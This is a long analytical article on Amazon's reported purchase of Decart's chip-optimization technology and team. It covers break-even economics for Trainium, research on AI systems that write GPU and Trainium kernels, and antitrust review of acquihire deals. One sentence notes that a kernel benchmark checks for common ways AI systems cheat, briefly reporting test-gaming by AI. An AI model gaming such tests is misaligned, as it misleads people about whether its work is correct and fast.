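Customers who rent Lucy by the second could probably keep using the current version as long as somebody runs the servers. Oasis 3 needs more attention, because a carmaker can't rely on a simulator in which cars drive through objects, and there may be nobody left at Decart to fix it. Cogito, the language-model service, would have even less reason to remain separate, since it mostly rents out other developers' models and its main advantage is DOS.

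The remaining company could still have much of the $300 million from May, because a buyer of technology doesn't normally take the seller's cash. The shareholders would keep any unspent cash and the models, in addition to what Amazon pays. They could hire a new team, sell the models or close the company. It is unclear who would manage the company. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 during the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, joined Decart's management this year, according to שחף and ליאור. Amazon, however, named only the three founders among the people it is hiring.

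### The largest Israeli technology sales

NEWSru.co.il ranked the deal as the largest purchase of an Israeli AI company and the fifth-largest in Israeli technology. The order below uses the buyers' announced prices for every deal except Decart.

| Company | Buyer | Year announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | Google | 2025 | $32 billion |
| CyberArk | Palo Alto Networks | 2025 | About $25 billion |
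| Mobileye | Intel | 2017 | $15.3 billion |
| Armis | ServiceNow | 2025 | $7.75 billion |
| Decart (technology and team) | Amazon | 2026 | About $7.5 billion, as reported |
| Mellanox | Nvidia | 2019 | $6.9 billion |

Decart's fifth place is not very secure. If only about $7 billion is certain, as Calcalist's version implies, the deal is barely larger than Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. US consumer prices have also risen by more than a quarter since 2019, so Mellanox cost more in real terms.

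Amazon is paying $7.5 billion, or about $70 million for each of the 106 employees Globes counted at Decart in August, and apparently isn't getting the whole company. The deal is also by far Amazon's largest purchase in Israel, at 20 times the $375 million it paid for Annapurna Labs.

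## What the technology could be worth to Amazon

Amazon would recover the reported $7.5 billion price in five years if DOS made its Trainium chips 10% more productive and those chips cost $15 billion a year to own and run. The Trainium business may already be near that size, and it is growing fast. But the gain also has to last, and AI systems can now write and tune chip code, with some already doing so for Trainium with help from Amazon's engineers.

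### A break-even estimate

Suppose Amazon's Trainium chips run at 40% of their peak rate on average and Decart's software raises this to 44%. The same chips then do 10% more work. If they cost $15 billion a year, including depreciation, buildings, electricity and staff, Amazon would otherwise have to spend another $1.5 billion a year to get that extra work, or $7.5 billion over five years. If the gain were only 2%, the chips would have to cost $75 billion a year for the software to save the same amount.

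The calculation has three inputs:

value = *gain in output* × *yearly cost of the chips* × *years the gain lasts*

The value of DOS to Amazon depends as much on how many years the gain lasts as on its size. Amazon's engineers are improving Trainium's software without Decart, so DOS is worth only what it adds to their work. If they would have found the same 10% two years later, Amazon is paying for two years of that gain.

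| Gain in output | Yearly chip cost needed, five-year lead | Yearly chip cost needed, two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $75 billion | $188 billion |
| 5% | $30 billion | $75 billion |
| 10% | $15 billion | $38 billion |
| 20% | $7.5 billion | $19 billion |

The table leaves out interest, which is reasonable if Amazon pays in yearly instalments, because the payments and savings then arrive at about the same time. If Amazon paid everything at closing and wanted a 10% yearly return, the $15 billion would become about $20 billion.

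The estimate also assumes that the gain starts on the first day and applies to every chip. If DOS helped with only half of the chips, all the amounts in the table would double.

Finally, Amazon has to have a use for the extra work, and at the moment it clearly does. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

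### Trainium's revenue and Amazon's spending

The closest public figure for the size of the Trainium business is the revenue from all of Amazon's own chips. By the second quarter of 2026, that revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year and growing at triple-digit rates, according to Chen's report on Amazon's earnings call, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (2026). The total includes Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and Nitro, its chip for networking and security, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026).

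Suppose Trainium accounts for $15 billion of that revenue. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on third-quarter sales of $46 billion, so costs were about 61% of sales. At the same ratio, Trainium would cost about $9.2 billion a year, and DOS would have to raise Trainium's output by 16% to pay for itself in five years.

If those costs rose by 50% a year, well below the current growth in revenue, they would total about $121 billion over five years. A much smaller gain, about 6%, would then be enough.

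Amazon's building plans suggest that such growth is realistic. It expects to spend about $220 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, D'Innocenzio wrote. It expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). The 2026 total also pays for robots and satellites, and Amazon buys a lot of Nvidia hardware. If a quarter of the total, $55 billion, went on Trainium and the data centres around it, and the equipment and buildings lasted five years, the 2026 purchases would cost $11 billion a year before electricity. A second year of similar purchases would bring the annual cost well above the $15 billion in the estimate.

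The reported price equals about 12 days of Amazon's capital spending this year. Almost any purchase would look small next to that spending, but Amazon is short of spare cash. Its free cash flow, the cash left after paying for equipment and buildings, was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September. Its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it published the results.

### How much of the gain Amazon would keep

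Amazon benefits most directly when it runs the models itself. On Bedrock, customers generally pay for the text a model processes, so if each chip produces 10% more text, Amazon keeps the saving until competition forces it to cut prices. Trainium handles most of Bedrock's traffic, according to 金融界. Amazon reported that the number of tokens Bedrock processes grew almost 17-fold in a year. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy thinks Bedrock could become as big as EC2, the AWS service for renting computers. DOS may not help with all of this traffic, because Anthropic writes its own Trainium kernels.

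Faster software first benefits customers who rent Trainium by the hour, because they need fewer hours. Amazon reportedly claimed that Trainium and Graviton saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter. Amazon gains only if it can rent out the freed chips, raise its prices or attract new customers. At AWS's current profit margin, it would need $3.9 billion a year in new sales, only about 2% of AWS's yearly sales, to earn $1.5 billion. But a customer who switches from Nvidia GPUs to Trainium within AWS adds only the difference in profit between the two.

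The biggest Trainium customers may need little help with optimization. 金融界 reported that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips and that OpenAI has committed to using 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from 2027. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) noted that OpenAI already has AI models rewrite and tune the GPU kernels it uses in production. OpenAI could presumably do the same for Trainium.

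Selling chips to other data centres would bring in nothing before late 2027, when Amazon reportedly intends to start. In the earlier example, a chip sells for $20,000 and half of that is profit. At that rate, Amazon would have to sell 750,000 chips that buyers would have turned down without DOS to recover $7.5 billion from these sales alone.

Decart's engineers could also improve the design of later chips. If their advice made one generation 3% more productive, and Amazon spent $30 billion a year on it, the improvement would be worth $900 million a year. But these gains would probably start only after Trainium4, late in the founders' five years. Amazon also has other ways to improve its designs. It told the press that AI agents now finish some circuit design work in about a week instead of months, and that the resulting circuits are almost 30% more energy-efficient.

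Keeping the team from a rival is worth something even if DOS does little for Trainium. Google, for example, might have used the team to make TPUs cheaper to run. If a sale to a rival had a one-in-three chance of happening and would have cost Amazon $3 billion in lost business, preventing it was worth $1 billion. Anthropic withdrew and Nvidia refused to reopen talks, so it is hard to argue that the chance was high unless another bidder was waiting.

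Most of the value therefore has to come from Bedrock and rented capacity. In both cases, the value depends on DOS continuing to outperform what Amazon and its customers could do without it.

### How AI systems write kernels

An AI system writes a kernel by trial and error. It drafts code, compiles and runs it, and compares the output with a known correct result. If the output is right, it measures the speed, changes the code and tries again.

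*NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at AWS for Trainium. In one example, a language model had to write a kernel that multiplies two tables of numbers. Its first attempt called a function that doesn't exist in NKI, and the compiler's error message included the right one. The second attempt used a table of the wrong shape, and the third compiled but produced wrong numbers. On the fourth attempt, the model added up the partial results correctly and the kernel passed.

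Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6% of 150 tasks when it had one attempt and no tools, but 77% when it could compile and test its code up to ten times. On the hardest third, which involved whole components of AI models, its success rate rose from zero to 74%. A model that has seen very little Trainium code can apparently learn much of what it needs from the compiler. However, these tests checked only whether the kernels worked, and a correct kernel can be very slow.

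*AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for speeding up working kernels, which AWS engineers also helped develop. It divides the job among three AI agents. A planner studies measurements of a kernel and suggests a change, an executor writes the new code, and a summarizer records what made fast versions faster for the others to use later. In one case, the planner found that a kernel rearranged the same block of numbers 16 times, once per pass through a loop. Moving that step out of the loop meant doing it only once.

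In each round, AccelOpt starts from six kernels, writes up to 144 new ones and keeps the best six. Over 16 rounds on NKIBench, a set of 14 kernels from real language models, it raised average performance from 49% to 61% of the theoretical limit on first-generation Trainium, and from 45% to 59% on Trainium2. The best single setup cost $139 in model fees. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 for many separate attempts gave about the same speedup for $5,807.

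On first-generation Trainium, that is about 24% more work from the same chip. If such kernels take up half of a model's running time, the whole model runs about 11% faster, slightly more than the gain in the break-even estimate.

The comparison makes AccelOpt look better than it is, because Amazon's compiler wrote most of the starting kernels and Decart's engineers would also have beaten those. People had written versions of two of the kernels. AccelOpt's version of one reached 54.6% of the limit, against 52.7% for the best of three versions in Amazon's tutorial, and its version of the other ran 1.4 times as fast as Amazon's sample code. But tutorials and samples are meant for teaching, and may be well short of the best that Amazon's specialists can do.

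AccelOpt also got stuck on a small multiplication that filled only half of Trainium's matrix unit in one direction. It found almost no useful changes, and in three late rounds none of its kernels gave correct results.

### Results from newer models

AccelOpt used models from 2025. Most tests of newer models have been on other chips, where code written by some AI systems now competes with the best human code.

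KernelBench, a 2025 set of GPU tasks, became the standard test, but it compares kernels with fairly weak alternatives. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports that a system called CUDA Agent beat PyTorch's own compiler on every task in KernelBench's first two levels and on 92% of the third. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) introduced a harder test with 235 problems from 124 AI models. The test measures how close a kernel comes to the hardware's limit, so weak alternatives can't inflate the score. It also checks for common ways AI systems cheat.

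*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu et al., November 2026) compared AI-written kernels with expert libraries and with the output of other AI systems. Claude Fable 5.1 planned how to divide the work and move the data, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the code. ForgeKernel matched or beat the code it was compared with in 25 of 29 tests on Nvidia GPUs and was 10% faster on average, counting its best run for each test.

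The agents could run, time and disassemble the kernel they were trying to beat, but could not see its source code. If Amazon gives customers DOS kernels they can run, a rival with similar agents might match those kernels without getting the source code.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) tested a system on attention, which specialists have been tuning for years. The system's kernels were 10% faster than the fastest available alternatives on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and 7% faster on Blackwell. The gains over open-source code alone were larger. On Blackwell, Nvidia's own library was still faster at processing long prompts and at generating text for many users at once, which are two of the most common jobs in a commercial service.

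Huang and colleagues found a similar limit on Arm processors, including Amazon's Graviton. The best AI system ran 2.74 times as fast as a widely used general library, but reached only 70% of the speed of kernels that Arm's specialists had tuned by hand. They also had Claude Fable 5.1 write 18 kernels for two small language models. With these kernels, the models processed prompts 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast but generated text only 4 to 10% faster, probably because memory bandwidth was the bottleneck.

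Large gains are not guaranteed on less common accelerators either. *AscendGYM* (2026) reports that about 70% of the combinations it tested on Huawei's chips gained less than 20%. But even a 10% gain would be very valuable to a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips.

Decart also has competition from other engineering teams. 金融界 reported that Odyssey, a world-model startup, achieved an MFU above 85% on Trainium3 in some compute-heavy tasks, slightly above the 80% Decart has claimed for its own video model. Both figures come from companies with an interest in the chip, but they suggest that Decart is no longer the only outside team that can use Trainium3 so fully.

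### What is harder to automate

AI systems that write kernels depend on a quick and exact test, in which a computer checks within seconds that a new kernel gives the same output as the old one. When engineers redesign a model to suit a chip, as Decart did with Lucy 2, the output changes, so they have to train the new model, or at least a smaller version of it, to find out whether it is still good. An AI system therefore can't try thousands of redesigns for $139.

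This is a good reason to value Decart's people more than their existing code. But Amazon designed Ergo and Trainium3SR together before it owned any of Decart's technology, and AI systems are taking over more of the research into model design.

Specialists may gain the most from AI that writes kernels because they know what to ask for. At Meta, engineers wrote down their rules for tuning kernels on AMD's GPUs and gave them to AI agents. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), the agents came close to expert performance in about a tenth of the development time. In one kernel, several parts of the chip were competing to update the same numbers in memory. The agent followed the engineers' rules and had each part add up its results locally, then write them out once at the end.

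Huang and colleagues also found that expert advice about common mistakes on one new type of hardware doubled the average speed of a model's kernels. That average was still only 17% of what experts had achieved, and some kernels got slower.

With such tools, Decart's 100 people could tune far more models than they could by hand. But the same evidence could also suggest that the price is too high. Once specialists have written their rules down, other engineers can use them, and Meta's paper suggests that its own rules would carry over to Trainium with modest extra work. Amazon may need Decart's engineers to write good rules for Trainium, but it might not need all of those engineers for five years.

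AI systems struggle to write code for new chips because they have few examples to learn from. Huang and colleagues tested five models on an established set of Arm instructions and a newer set that multiplies matrices differently. Relative to expert code, three models' code was less than half as fast on the newer set as on the established one. The two Claude models had no such drop, so this weakness may not last.

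Sometimes the tools for a new chip don't exist yet. Each Trainium3 core includes eight small general-purpose processors that suit irregular work, such as looking up entries in a large table. Amazon's official tools for writing custom programs for these processors support only older chips. In *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity*, He and Cong (2026) worked out how Amazon's software loads such programs and built their own tool for Trainium3. In a memory module from a DeepSeek model, their tool made table lookups up to 4.95 times as fast as hand-tuned code and the whole module up to 14% faster. Only two of the model's 40 layers contain the module, so the complete model would gain much less. An AI system limited to the official tools couldn't have found this improvement, however many kernels it tried.

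People also need a long time to master a new chip. Zhang and colleagues noted that after Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, attention kernels took about a year to reach 37% of the chip's peak performance and another year to approach 85%. A team that could shorten that process for each generation of Trainium would be valuable even if everyone else caught up later.

### Judgements on the price

Public comment on the price has been brief. In October, when the reported figure was about $7 billion, Ehsan (2026) noted in *Amazon Wants to Pay $7 Billion for a 3-Year-Old AI Startup* that Decart had "barely 100 employees and no disclosed revenue", but also wrote that the real prize was not its video models. Peddie's point about outside sales of Trainium is still the clearest commercial argument for the deal. Neither argument explains a price of $7.5 billion rather than, say, $3 billion.

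The price is about $75 million per person for a team of 100. The same money would pay 1,500 engineers $1 million a year each for five years. Amazon could not find that many people who already know Trainium, but it could train some and give them AI systems that write kernels. The price is therefore hard to defend as a way of hiring staff, unless Decart's engineers can do things that a much larger team could not.

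The existing code probably isn't worth $7.5 billion by itself either. Much of it will need rewriting for Trainium4, and AI systems can already greatly improve ordinary Trainium kernels for very little money. Decart also hasn't published a test showing how far DOS is ahead of those systems.

A lead on each new chip is a better justification. Suppose Decart's team gets 20% more work out of a new Trainium six months before Amazon's other engineers would, and the chips cost $20 billion a year. That lead is worth $2 billion. If the team gains the same lead on Trainium4 and each of the next two generations, the total is $6 billion, and Bedrock's growth or a few large new customers could make up the rest. But if AI systems let Amazon's other engineers catch up in one month instead of six, the three leads would be worth only $1 billion in total.

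## How competition authorities treat deals that buy technology and hire the team

Amazon is buying Decart's technology and hiring the people who wrote it. Under US law, a company that buys valuable technology usually has to notify the government and wait before it can complete the purchase, but a company that only hires people does not. Since 2024, large technology companies have made several deals that combined hiring with a licence instead of a purchase, and US officials suspect that some of the companies did this to avoid a review. Amazon has made such deals itself, but it chose a more conventional purchase for Decart.

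### Shares, assets and licences

| Structure | What the buyer gets | What the seller keeps | US filing before closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of shares | Control of the company, with its contracts and debts | Nothing, if the buyer takes all the shares | Usually required above $133.9 million |
| Purchase of assets | Whatever the contract lists | Everything else | Usually required above $133.9 million |
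| License-and-hire deal | The right to use the technology, and the staff who accept jobs | The company and its technology | Often none, if the licence is non-exclusive |

The Clayton Act, the main US merger law, prohibits a company from buying "any part" of another's shares or assets if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, as the law firm Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) explained. Amazon's purchase of DOS therefore falls under the act even if Amazon never owns a Decart share. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets in advance.

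A startup that grants a non-exclusive licence keeps its software and can license it to others, so no asset changes owner. Hiring its employees isn't a purchase of assets either, because employees aren't property. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) reported that officials think companies may be using hiring and non-exclusive licensing to avoid a filing. An exclusive licence is harder to keep outside the HSR Act. If only Amazon were allowed to use DOS, Decart would own it in name only, and US agencies generally treat such a licence as a purchase.

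Amazon could have taken a non-exclusive licence and hired the team within days, but Decart would still have owned DOS and could have licensed it to Nvidia or Google. Amazon could have prevented that only by buying the technology or taking an exclusive licence, and either would probably require a filing.

A license-and-hire deal gives the buyer limited protection from antitrust review. HSR rules forbid companies from structuring a transaction to avoid reporting, and WilmerHale noted that the agencies can investigate and challenge deals that needed no filing. The buyer's main advantage is that the agencies may not learn of the deal until it is done.

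### Filing in the United States

The $133.9 million threshold has applied since 17 February 2026, and the government adjusts it every year. Amazon's reported price is 56 times the threshold.

The deal could still be exempt from reporting, because companies don't have to report a purchase of assets located abroad unless those assets brought in more than $133.9 million in US sales in the seller's last financial year. Decart's total revenue is probably lower than that, and most of its staff work in Israel. However, Deutscher gave the startup's full name as Decart.AI Inc., which suggests an American parent company. If that company owns DOS, the exemption probably doesn't apply.

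In an ordinary case, the buyer and seller each send a form to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), which decide between them who will investigate. Companies currently need to file only a short form. The FTC introduced a much longer version in February 2025, but a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, and an appeals court refused to keep it in force during the FTC's appeal. Companies may still choose the longer form, according to the FTC's *Request for Public Comment* (2026). Only the longer form requires a description of supply relationships, which would have to cover any rivals of Amazon that use DOS.

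The agencies hoped to propose new rules by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *HSR Update* (2026). Those rules could take effect in 2027, probably too late to apply to this deal.

After the filing, the companies must usually wait 30 days before closing. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* explains that the agency can let this period run out, end it early if asked, or issue a "second request" for more documents and data. If Amazon and Decart filed on 23 November, the day of the announcement, the first period ends on 23 December. Until closing, they can continue their existing work on Trainium, but Amazon cannot start managing Decart's engineers as its own.

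A second request extends the waiting period until both companies have complied, and normally for another 30 days after that. Companies often agree to wait longer. On 2 December 2026, the FTC and several states sued to stop the uniform company Cintas from buying its rival UniFirst, two months after both had certified that they had complied (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260*). Companies reported a preliminary total of 2,555 transactions in the year to September 2026, and only a small share ended in court.

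The DOJ now offers a narrower "targeted" second request, which lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* considered friendly to business. According to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*, the FTC now challenges mergers only in federal court, whereas it used to challenge some before its own administrative judge as well.

Failing to file properly can be expensive. The investment firm KKR faces a proposed penalty of $250 million for alleged HSR violations, Robinson reported.

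### Earlier license-and-hire deals

In the best-known earlier deals, the startup continued to exist and kept its technology. The law firm Mintz (2026) called this model "reverse acquihiring".

| Deal | Date | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Founders and many of the 70 employees |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | Chief executive and part of the team |
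| Amazon and Covariant | August 2024 | Not disclosed | Three founders and about a quarter of the staff |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | About $20 billion | Founder and other senior staff |
| Amazon and Decart | November 2026 | About $7.5 billion, for a purchase | Three founders, researchers and engineers |

Microsoft paid Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, for the right to sell its models through Microsoft's cloud. Inflection used most of the cash to pay its investors 1.5 times what they had put in, according to Sherwood News, so for them the deal worked much like a sale of the company.

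The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger. Microsoft had not bought Inflection, but the CMA considered the team, its know-how and the licence together to be a business that Microsoft had acquired. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Two months later, Germany's competition authority agreed that such a deal could be a merger, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for German merger control to apply. By the CMA's reasoning, Amazon's deal is even more clearly a merger, since Amazon will also own the technology.

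In the US, the FTC opened inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's deal with Adept, a developer of AI agents. An unnamed source said the Inflection inquiry was about whether Microsoft had tried to avoid merger disclosure rules, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon/Adept Deal Subject of FTC Inquiry*. Neither inquiry has led to a public court case.

Covariant, a robotics startup, gave Amazon a non-exclusive licence to its models, as The Decoder reported. Its chief operating officer took over, one co-founder stayed, and the company kept its customers in industries such as groceries and pharmaceuticals, according to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*. Covariant could keep serving them because it still had its technology and most of its staff. Decart will probably have neither, so it is much less likely to remain a competitor in optimization software.

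Nvidia's deal with Groq raised a more direct competition problem, because Groq designed chips that competed with Nvidia's. Groq kept its cloud service and appointed a new chief executive, but its founder Jonathan Ross and other leaders joined Nvidia.

### The FTC's response

In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of cloud companies' investments in AI developers, including Amazon's in Anthropic. They warned that such partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers. A year later, the agency's leaders began speaking publicly about acquihires.

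FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said on 15 January 2026 that the agency could examine a talent deal even if the companies had never filed it for review, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The next day, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was starting to check whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Ferguson ruled out a single rule for all acquihires but was considering new guidance, according to WilmerHale. Meador also worried that companies might hire specialists mainly to keep them away from rivals.

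In February, several senators told the FTC and DOJ that these deals were "de facto mergers", Torys reported. In March, the two agencies asked for public comments on possible changes to the HSR merger-reporting rules. They wrote that some unreported deals left a startup "intact but not competitively viable", and said they might extend the rules to acquihires and some non-exclusive licences. A day later, the FTC's top antitrust official said reverse acquihires appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

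The technology industry group CCIA (2026) accepted that companies needed clarity about these deals, but wanted the agencies to show first which competition problems their existing powers could not address. Haynes Boone reported that the attorneys general of California and four other jurisdictions asked for more disclosure of acquihires. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had got better at finding acquihires before they closed and was studying whether its powers were sufficient.

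None of these statements announced a lawsuit over an acquihire, and the agencies were generally lenient with technology mergers. The law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) described the first half of 2026 as a more permissive period in which the agencies cleared or declined to challenge several large deals. Officials objected mainly to deals that might never be reported to them. Filing for merger review avoids that objection, which may be one reason Amazon agreed to a purchase. The authorities still have to decide whether the purchase would harm competition.

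### How the deal could harm competition

Amazon could stop licensing DOS to rivals. Decart reportedly has contracts to build the software into large cloud providers' fleets of Nvidia GPUs, and those providers probably compete with AWS. Without DOS, they would get less work out of each GPU, and some of their customers might move to Amazon.

Competition authorities usually consider whether a buyer could hurt rivals by withholding a product and whether it would gain by doing so. A gain seems easy to achieve here. Suppose these licences earn $50 million a year in profit. At AWS's operating margin of about 39%, Amazon would replace that profit with about $130 million in new cloud sales, less than 0.1% of AWS's annual sales. Harm to rivals is harder to show because it depends on what they could use instead.

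Customers could also lose a neutral adviser on chips, because Amazon has little reason to help them leave Trainium. Companies that use DOS to adapt their models to Trainium could therefore find it harder to switch again, much as customers who rely on CUDA now find it hard to leave Nvidia's chips.

Decart's engineers have tuned code for Nvidia and Google chips, and may have seen confidential plans for new chips or details of how other cloud companies run their models. Anyone can learn much of what they know by renting a chip and measuring it, but not future designs or customers' workloads. Authorities often require a buyer to keep such confidential information away from staff who could misuse it. That would be difficult at Amazon, because the engineers who have the information are the ones it wants to work on Trainium.

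Meador's worry about hoarding talent seems less relevant. Amazon has an obvious use for the team, which has worked on its chips since 2025.

### Why the harm may be limited

Nvidia and Google don't need Decart to make their chips usable. Both write their own kernels and compilers, and their customers can use free serving programs such as vLLM or pay companies such as Modular and Baseten for faster ones. AI systems that write kernels are another alternative.

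The failed sale talks also suggest that DOS is replaceable. Anthropic inspected Decart and withdrew, and Nvidia reportedly declined to reopen negotiations. Nvidia would probably have reopened them if it thought losing DOS to a competitor would seriously harm it.

An investigator might reasonably treat the $7.5 billion price as evidence that Amazon's rivals could not easily do without Decart's software and team. Amazon could answer that the value comes from Decart's work on Trainium, which helps Amazon without making Nvidia's chips worse. A second request would let the agency compare this answer with what Amazon's managers wrote when they approved the price.

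Amazon looks like a challenger in AI chips but a market leader in cloud computing. Nvidia's chip sales in one recent quarter were more than four times what Amazon's entire chip business was earning per year in mid-2026. Better Trainium software would give buyers a stronger alternative to Nvidia, so blocking the deal could protect the dominant company. In cloud computing, however, AWS is the largest provider, and its smaller competitors might lose access to DOS.

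Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, another Israeli startup whose software gets more work out of AI chips, is a useful precedent. The European Commission considered whether Nvidia, as the dominant GPU maker, could use the deal to make its chips work less well with competing software. It approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024, partly because customers had credible alternatives to Run:ai. Amazon is much weaker in chips than Nvidia was. But Run:ai's software worked only with Nvidia's GPUs, so Nvidia could not have used the deal to withdraw support for competing chips.

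On balance, the case for clearance looks stronger. It would weaken if investigators found a large cloud provider that depends on DOS and has no good replacement for it.

### The future of DOS on Nvidia and Google chips

Amazon has not announced whether it will keep offering DOS for competitors' chips. The Nvidia version is more likely to survive, at least inside Amazon, which could use it on the Nvidia GPUs in its own cloud without licensing it to others.

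Amazon has no such use for the TPU version, because it doesn't run its cloud on Google's chips. Amazon would mainly be paying to improve a competitor's product.

Decart's existing customers may have some protection, because their contracts run for one or more years and Amazon may have to honour any it takes over. For contracts Amazon doesn't take over, Decart would need Amazon's permission to keep supplying the software.

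Amazon could also let the software become outdated without cancelling anything. A version that nobody updates for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system would soon be of little use, so a promise only to keep DOS available would give customers little protection. They would need Amazon to promise updates for new chips, within a set time and by engineers who know the code. Or Amazon could publish the Nvidia and Google versions as open source, so that others could maintain them.

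### Which authorities may review it

None of the press reports names the authorities whose clearance Amazon needs or says whether the companies have filed. US agencies generally can't disclose filings, so the companies could have filed there without the public knowing. The FTC is perhaps more likely than the DOJ to handle any US filing, since it looked into Amazon's deal with Adept.

Amazon gave no date for closing the Decart deal, which may mean it expects the process to take some time. When it agreed in August 2026 to buy DuckLabs, a database company in Amsterdam, it said it expected to close "shortly".

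Israel's Competition Authority could review the deal because Israeli merger law also covers a purchase of most of a company's assets. Whether the companies must file there depends on their sales and market shares in Israel. Most of Decart's employees work in the country, but the company may sell too little there to require a filing. If the companies must file, the authority initially has 30 days to review the deal and can take longer.

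Decart is almost certainly too small for an automatic review by the European Commission, which requires at least two of the companies to have sales above €100 million in the EU. A member state with the power to review the deal could refer it to the Commission, as Italy did with Run:ai. According to Torys, the Commission has encouraged member states to refer acquihires. Germany can review deals worth more than €400 million even if the target has few sales, but the target must do substantial business there.

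The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic in 2024 without an in-depth inquiry, because Anthropic's British revenue and the companies' combined market share were too small, Newsday reported. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review a purchase by a company with a third of some UK market and more than £350 million in UK sales, if the target has a link to the country. The CMA found in 2025 that AWS had 30 to 40% of the British cloud market, so Amazon might meet the buyer's conditions, but it isn't clear that Decart has enough of a link to the UK.

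### Possible outcomes

Most likely, no authority will object, because Decart's sales are small, substitutes are available and the agencies have recently been lenient. Amazon can then close the deal in the winter, once the US waiting period ends and it has any foreign approvals it needs.

A second request could delay closing well into 2027. The delay would hurt Amazon even if it eventually won approval, because it plans to launch Trainium4 in the second half of the year and wants Decart's engineers to work on its software before then.

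An authority could also approve the deal with conditions, such as continued licensing of DOS and limits on the use of rivals' information. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020, it similarly required Nvidia to keep its products compatible with other companies' equipment. In the US, Amazon would do well to offer any conditions early, because the FTC and DOJ complained in March that companies sometimes propose remedies too late for proper study. The agencies are considering whether to require a new filing when that happens.

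The FTC or DOJ could sue to block the purchase, but would have to persuade a federal judge that losing access to DOS would substantially harm competition. That would be hard to prove unless Decart's customers came forward, because there is so little public evidence of who uses the software.

Amazon could also abandon the deal before a final decision. In January 2024, it dropped its $1.7 billion deal to buy iRobot, which makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, after the EU signalled that it objected (Chan, 2024, *Amazon scraps $1.7 billion deal to buy Roomba maker iRobot*). Amazon had announced that deal almost a year and a half earlier. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Decart has more cash relative to its size, but a delay that long would be hard on a company whose founders and engineers all expect to leave.
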